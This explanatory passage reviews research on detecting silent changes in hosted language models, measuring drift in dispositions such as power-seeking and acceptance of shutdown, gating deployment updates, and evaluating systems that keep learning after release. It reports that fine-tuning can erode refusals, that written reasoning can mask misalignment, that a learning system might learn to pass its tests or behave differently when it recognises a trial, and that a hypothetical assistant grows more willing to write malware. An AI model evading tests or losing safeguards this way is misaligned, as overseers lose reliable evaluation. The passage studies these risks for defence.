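Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that Anthropic's bugs went undetected for weeks. Repeating a full set of test questions every hour would catch many such changes but costs too much for most users. Two cheaper methods check for tiny shifts in the probabilities the model uses to choose a single token.

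The first method, from the 2025 paper on log probabilities, sends the model the letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests because a provider processes many users' requests together and on different machines. The method therefore collects ten replies at each of two times and averages each token's log probability.

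Suppose one token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10. The mean absolute change is 0.08. To test whether chance could explain it, a program repeatedly splits the 20 replies into two random groups and recalculates the mean absolute change. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 0.08 or more, the difference is significant at the usual level.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its overall AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for comparing longer written answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

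They also checked 189 real services every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

The 2026 method needs only the model's reply. It finds prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, then samples replies at the lowest temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and each token's probability depends on its logit divided by the temperature. If two logits are equal, each token has a 50% chance. If an update raises one of them by 0.01, its chance at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%. The test can therefore detect small updates by using the same kind of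 near ties that make a classifier's answers fragile.

To detect changes in a hosted model, a program first sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Finding these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The program later sends the same prompts again and compares the answers. The method was as accurate as tests that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only text.

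A developer can use either method to detect a change, but not to determine what changed or whether it matters. For example, new graphics processors could trigger an alarm without making any useful answer worse.

### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measures important changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions had six wordings. A further 35 questions were harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers as aligned or not.

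Kaplan first tested the method on unchanged models. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then altered models by known amounts, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some correct and some subtly harmful. Kaplan trained the comparison model the same way but with only correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions.

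| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and doing so hid most of the damage. At 75% harmful answers, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points less aligned with it off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of the drift. A provider or developer who shortens a model's reasoning to save money could expose a problem that earlier tests had missed.

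Kaplan defines the method's resolution as the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more. The 4.7-point fall in the table is too small to separate from noise. For the harmful requests, the resolution was coarser, at 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

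An average over all dispositions can hide drift in one of them, just as average accuracy can hide negative flips. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall share of aligned answers fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

The study used two small open models and did not test closed models or providers' updates. Hosted models would be harder to test because customers can't choose the server, and readings of the same unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Customers also can't obtain a matched version trained without the suspect data, so they could measure a change but would struggle to identify its cause.

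### What deployers can do

Developers who build products on a hosted model can start by requesting a pinned version where one exists. This protects them if the provider points the model's general name to a different version, but not necessarily if it changes filters or servers. The protection also ends when the provider retires the pinned version. Running an open-weight model on their own machines gives developers control over the weights and the software around them.

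*Test Before You Deploy*, from April 2026, proposes treating each new version like an update to any other software a product depends on. Developers first write down what the product requires, which the paper calls a production contract. They then group test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, run each several times, and record the model's name and the date. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its own threshold and holds the update for review if any group fails. For a coding assistant, the example thresholds are:

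- more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, including some mandatory ones
- 100% of structured outputs have the right format
- no generated code violates the security rules.

Setting a separate threshold for each group keeps a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. If an update fails, developers can rewrite their prompts, change the product or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

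The thresholds in the paper are intuitive, but random variation makes them hard to set. A model that passes 96% of database tests in the long run would miss the first threshold 37% of the time if developers ran only 100 tests. Even after 100 correctly formatted outputs in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%.

*Test Before You Deploy* reports a trial of 25 prompts, each run three to five times. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure, but some prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain the failure.

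A gate can stop an update only if the developer can keep using the old version. When a provider changes the system behind an existing name, developers can find problems only by testing afterwards. They can find them sooner by running a cheap change detector every hour and the full set of tests whenever it detects a change. They would still need to run the full set regularly, because a detector that checks only a few tokens could miss a new filter that affects only certain requests.

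Contracts may also restrict outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. They propose legal protection for public-interest testing. They also want providers to log every change to components such as system prompts and filters, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a set threshold, and repeat the full safety evaluation after a large change in capability or refusals.

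## Systems that keep learning after release: safety tests and safeguards

Developers or providers chose to make most of the updates described so far. A system that learns while people use it can change with every conversation, without anyone deciding on each change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that current safety tests don't suit such systems. Testers examine the system at release, but as it learns, it moves away from the version they tested and may change differently for each user.

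Fazl Barez describes a hypothetical coding assistant in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published. The assistant refuses to write malware when evaluators test it, but after release it learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security, so the assistant learns that complying usually satisfies users. After thousands of conversations, it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

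One benefit of learning in use is that a system can correct its errors sooner. Barez notes that a frozen assistant can repeat a mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times. Users of a frozen system have to wait for the next version and hope that it fixes the problem.

### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels by what changes as the system learns.

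| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | A chatbot that adapts to earlier messages |
| Storage-based | Records outside the model | Across conversations | A chatbot's memory of its user |
| Parameter-based | The model's weights | Across conversations | Google's sleep framework |

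The first two levels are already common, while the third is mainly a subject of research. A system can combine all of them.

In the paper, the probability of an answer is p(answer | state, question), where the state includes earlier messages, stored records and the weights. In a frozen system the state never changes, so a test of the released version stays valid. If any of these changes, the same question can later get a different answer. New messages or records can cause this even if the weights stay the same.

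The system's state is too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking its behavioural profile, which describes what the system can do and what it tends to do. They call the profile's path over time its trajectory. Learning can alter parts of the profile that nobody meant to change. In one case they cite, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often.

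### Frozen weights, changing answers

Storing new knowledge outside a model's weights may prevent forgetting, because no training overwrites the old knowledge. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) built an image classifier on this idea in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*. They trained it on handwritten letters and froze it. To teach it a new digit, they add five labelled images of that digit to its memory. One part of the classifier turns the stored images and the image to be classified into short lists of numbers. Another part uses these lists and the stored images' labels to predict the label of the image being classified. The classifier gives a probability of zero to any digit with no stored images.

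When the digits arrived two at a time, Narayanan and colleagues' method reached a final accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 74.9% for the replay method DER++. Its average forgetting was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 27.3 for DER++. They write that their method forgets least in every setting, but in their results another method forgot slightly less on each of the three datasets.

The classifier can also lose many correct answers at once. In the worst case across five runs, accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s were added. Of the 320 images it had classified correctly, it now got 108 wrong. In 92 of those cases it labelled a 2 as a 7. Many of the 2s and three of the five stored 7s had strokes like those of the letter z. The strokes the classifier detected in the old images had barely changed, but the new 7s in memory now competed with the stored 2s. Deleting the stored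 6s and 7s should bring back nearly all the lost answers, but the classifier would then be unable to recognise 6s and 7s.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools, have a similar problem. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that an agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its old and new experiences compete for retrieval. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), saving new records readily helps an agent learn new things but clutters its memory with duplicates and contradictions.

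In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared memory designs on coding, research and reasoning tasks. They designed some task sequences so that later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones. These sequences showed differences in plasticity between designs more clearly than ordinary sequences did. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that better designs must balance plasticity with stable reuse.

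*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures stability and plasticity separately. It occasionally changes the conditions of a task, for example by moving to a new variant. An agent's gain on the first task after a change measures stability, because the agent can rely only on its earlier experience. Its gain on the tasks that follow measures plasticity. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that kept notes in a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information.

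Memory still helps overall in some tests. In *SCLATE* (2026), all ten models scored higher with every memory set-up than with no memory. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### How further training shifts safety behaviour

Learning that changes a model's weights can weaken its safety behaviour, because the same weights hold its skills and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the evidence comes from deliberate fine-tuning by developers, which Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count as learning in use, but a system that trained itself on users' data would face a similar risk.

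Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming. They tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias and acceptance of shutdown. The table covers 60 results, one for each model and aspect. "Unchanged" means a statistical test showed that any shift was smaller than 5 percentage points.

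| Method | Average size of shift (points) | Shifted | Unchanged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.96 | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.53 | 3 | 47 | 10 |

Reinforcement learning produced smaller shifts, which fits the earlier finding that it keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. The shifts from supervised fine-tuning ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points. Harmful and beneficial shifts were roughly in balance, so an average over all 15 aspects could hide them.

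Elcock and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. On two of the models, the average shift was 4.68 points without the penalty, 3.80 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5. Like plain distillation, the penalty undoes some improvements.

Stopping training early doesn't reliably prevent the damage. When one model was trained on mathematics, its score for following instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first check and 11.8 points by the end. Some other behaviours got worse early and then partly recovered, as in the stability gap.

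### Replaying refusals

Developers can treat lost refusals as a kind of catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it for three harmless tasks, using either ordinary fine-tuning or a continual-learning method. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, followed by the score on the new task.

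| Method | Mathematics (%) | Film reviews (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

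Dark experience replay, which makes the model reproduce its old outputs on stored examples, removed almost all the damage. Refresh learning, which adds a brief unlearning step to replay, gave even fewer unsafe answers but lost 8 points on film reviews. A-GEM, a more efficient version of Gradient Episodic Memory, did about as well as dark experience replay here and scored higher on all three new tasks.

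The advantage of dark experience replay appeared when the new data included harmful examples. With 10% harmful data in the mathematics task, training with this method led to unsafe answers to 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16.6% for A-GEM. The rate was 5.8% when safety examples were mixed into ordinary training, so matching the model's old outputs seems to help beyond replaying refusals. With 30% harmful data, the rate was 4.8% for dark experience replay and 59.9% for learning without forgetting.

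The protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of those that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With learning without forgetting, the model refused only 3.0%. However, that method's rates of unsafe answers are exactly the same with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which could be a copying error and needs checking. The experiments also cover only one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether refusals persist through a long series of updates.

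*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no stored safety examples. It leaves out training examples with unusually large gradients, which would change the weights most. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a series of four tasks, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the baseline and 11.8% when examples were selected at random. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients preserved more safety but lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the three models tested.

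Even with these methods, testing a model at release isn't enough. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that testing a model's outputs before an update can't guarantee that the model will stay aligned afterward.

### Testing a learning history

Ideally, developers would test a system after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. Instead, they want evaluators to run controlled trials of long learning histories before release:

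1. Put many copies of the system through long series of conversations or tasks.
2. Give each copy feedback and let it learn as it would in use.
3. At regular intervals, switch learning off and test the copy's abilities and safety behaviour.
4. Chart how the results change.

In a trial of a system that keeps learning, evaluators can write the conversations in advance, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its next task. They need to switch learning off during the tests because the system might otherwise learn to pass them. The system could still behave differently throughout the trial than it would in real use if it recognises that it is in a trial.

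A trial that tests too few histories can miss rare dangerous behaviour. If one history in 1,000 leads to such behaviour, a trial of 100 random histories has a 90% chance of missing it. A trial needs about 3,000 histories to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. In a service with a million users, about 1,000 people would have such a history.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, suggests what to record. It compares updates with the starting version, counts the driving cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats training with another random seed to help separate the effect of update order from chance. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks it discusses does any of this.

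The trials also provide data for training monitors that forecast behaviour. Each training record contains the system's state, the interactions that followed and the later test results. A monitor might estimate a 20% chance that, after its next 100 conversations, an assistant will refuse fewer than nine in ten dangerous requests. Developers could then act before the change happens. The forecasts are useful only if their probabilities are accurate.

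A monitor could also look inside the model. Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal representations of opposite behaviours, such as seeking power and not seeking it. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations from 0.57 to 0.95 across seven traits. They measured both at the same points in training, so the results don't yet show that the internal change gives early warning.

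### Why forecasts could fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that every learning system will be predictable. Their first concern is chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. If two copies of an assistant differ by 0.001 on some scale and the difference doubles with each conversation, it will be about 1 after ten conversations. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four conversations.

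A system could also settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour. For example, an agent might save a bad habit in its memory, retrieve it, act on it and save it again. Even if every copy in a trial settles into a harmless pattern, rare conversations could still lead to a harmful one. A trial can therefore reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. An attacker can also search for the conversations that a trial missed.

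It is not yet known whether real systems behave like this, so the paper proposes starting trials on today's systems. Developers could then favour designs that are easier to predict, such as an update rule that shrinks differences between copies over time. But such a rule can also make a system forget. If two copies with different pasts grow alike whenever they receive the same new inputs, each is gradually losing what it learned from its past.

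Pacchiardi and colleagues disagree with people who think that existing monitors, such as filters that block harmful outputs, are enough. They argue that a learning system may develop abilities or tendencies that a filter misses or catches too late. Developers also set up many monitors using the released version, so as the system changes, these monitors may raise alarms about inputs it now handles well or miss new kinds of failure.

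This reply is convincing for gradual changes such as growing flattery, where each answer looks harmless on its own. It is weaker for a filter that detects abusive language, since the words are equally abusive whichever version of the model produced them. The paper recommends keeping such filters alongside the new tests.

Another objection is that developers already can't test language-model agents thoroughly, because users keep building new kinds of agent from the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this problem but see it as a further reason to study how behaviour develops in use.

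### Gated updates, pauses and rollback

Developers can also control what a system learns by adding a gate that checks each proposed change before the system may use it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent that repairs software proposes new instructions for its own memory. The system tests each instruction and stores those it accepts under the type of task they came from.

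Across 27 random task orders, this agent scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with the shared memory thus did slightly worse than the one that learned nothing. In another comparison, which kept the accepted instructions the same, retrieving them by task type raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. So an instruction that passes its test can still do harm when the agent applies it to a different kind of task.

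The researchers saw no harmful instructions among the 63 the agent saved, but with so few, the true rate could still be almost 5%. Gates are also easier to build for software repair, where a program can check the result, than for behaviour such as flattery.

If a safety test compares each update only with the previous version, small losses can add up. A test that lets each update lower an assistant's refusal rate by one point could let the rate fall from 99% to 79% over 20 updates. Comparing every update with the released version avoids this. Barez similarly suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state before evaluators must test it again. He also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned.

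Pacchiardi and colleagues use gating in a broader sense, to stop a system from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover. They add circuit-breakers, which pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards behaviour the trials didn't explore.

How easily learning can be undone depends on where it is stored. A user can undo learning within a conversation by starting a new one. Developers can delete a harmful record from a memory, but they also have to find any summaries the system made from it. If the weights have changed, developers can restore an earlier copy, but this removes everything the system has learned since, including useful corrections. Removing only the harmful lesson is much harder, and Barez writes that nobody knows how to do it reliably. Pausing learning is less drastic, but it delays the corrections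 that make learning in use worthwhile.

### Rules for planned changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that their safeguards are voluntary, and they leave regulation to later work. Medical device regulators can already approve some changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

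The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the performance each new version must reach and how the manufacturer will release it. A plan for software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds a set share of known cases. The plan could not allow a change that turned the software into a test for a different disease. The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes, as well as changes that differ between hospitals.

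The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat a system's official assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system that learned only from the people it had selected could reinforce its own bias.

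Barez writes that current rules assume a clear line between development and use. These two provisions are partial exceptions because they allow a product to change after approval, but only if the developer can describe the changes beforehand. That is realistic for software that looks for one disease and has a fixed test of success. It is much harder for a general assistant whose changes depend on conversations its users haven't had yet.
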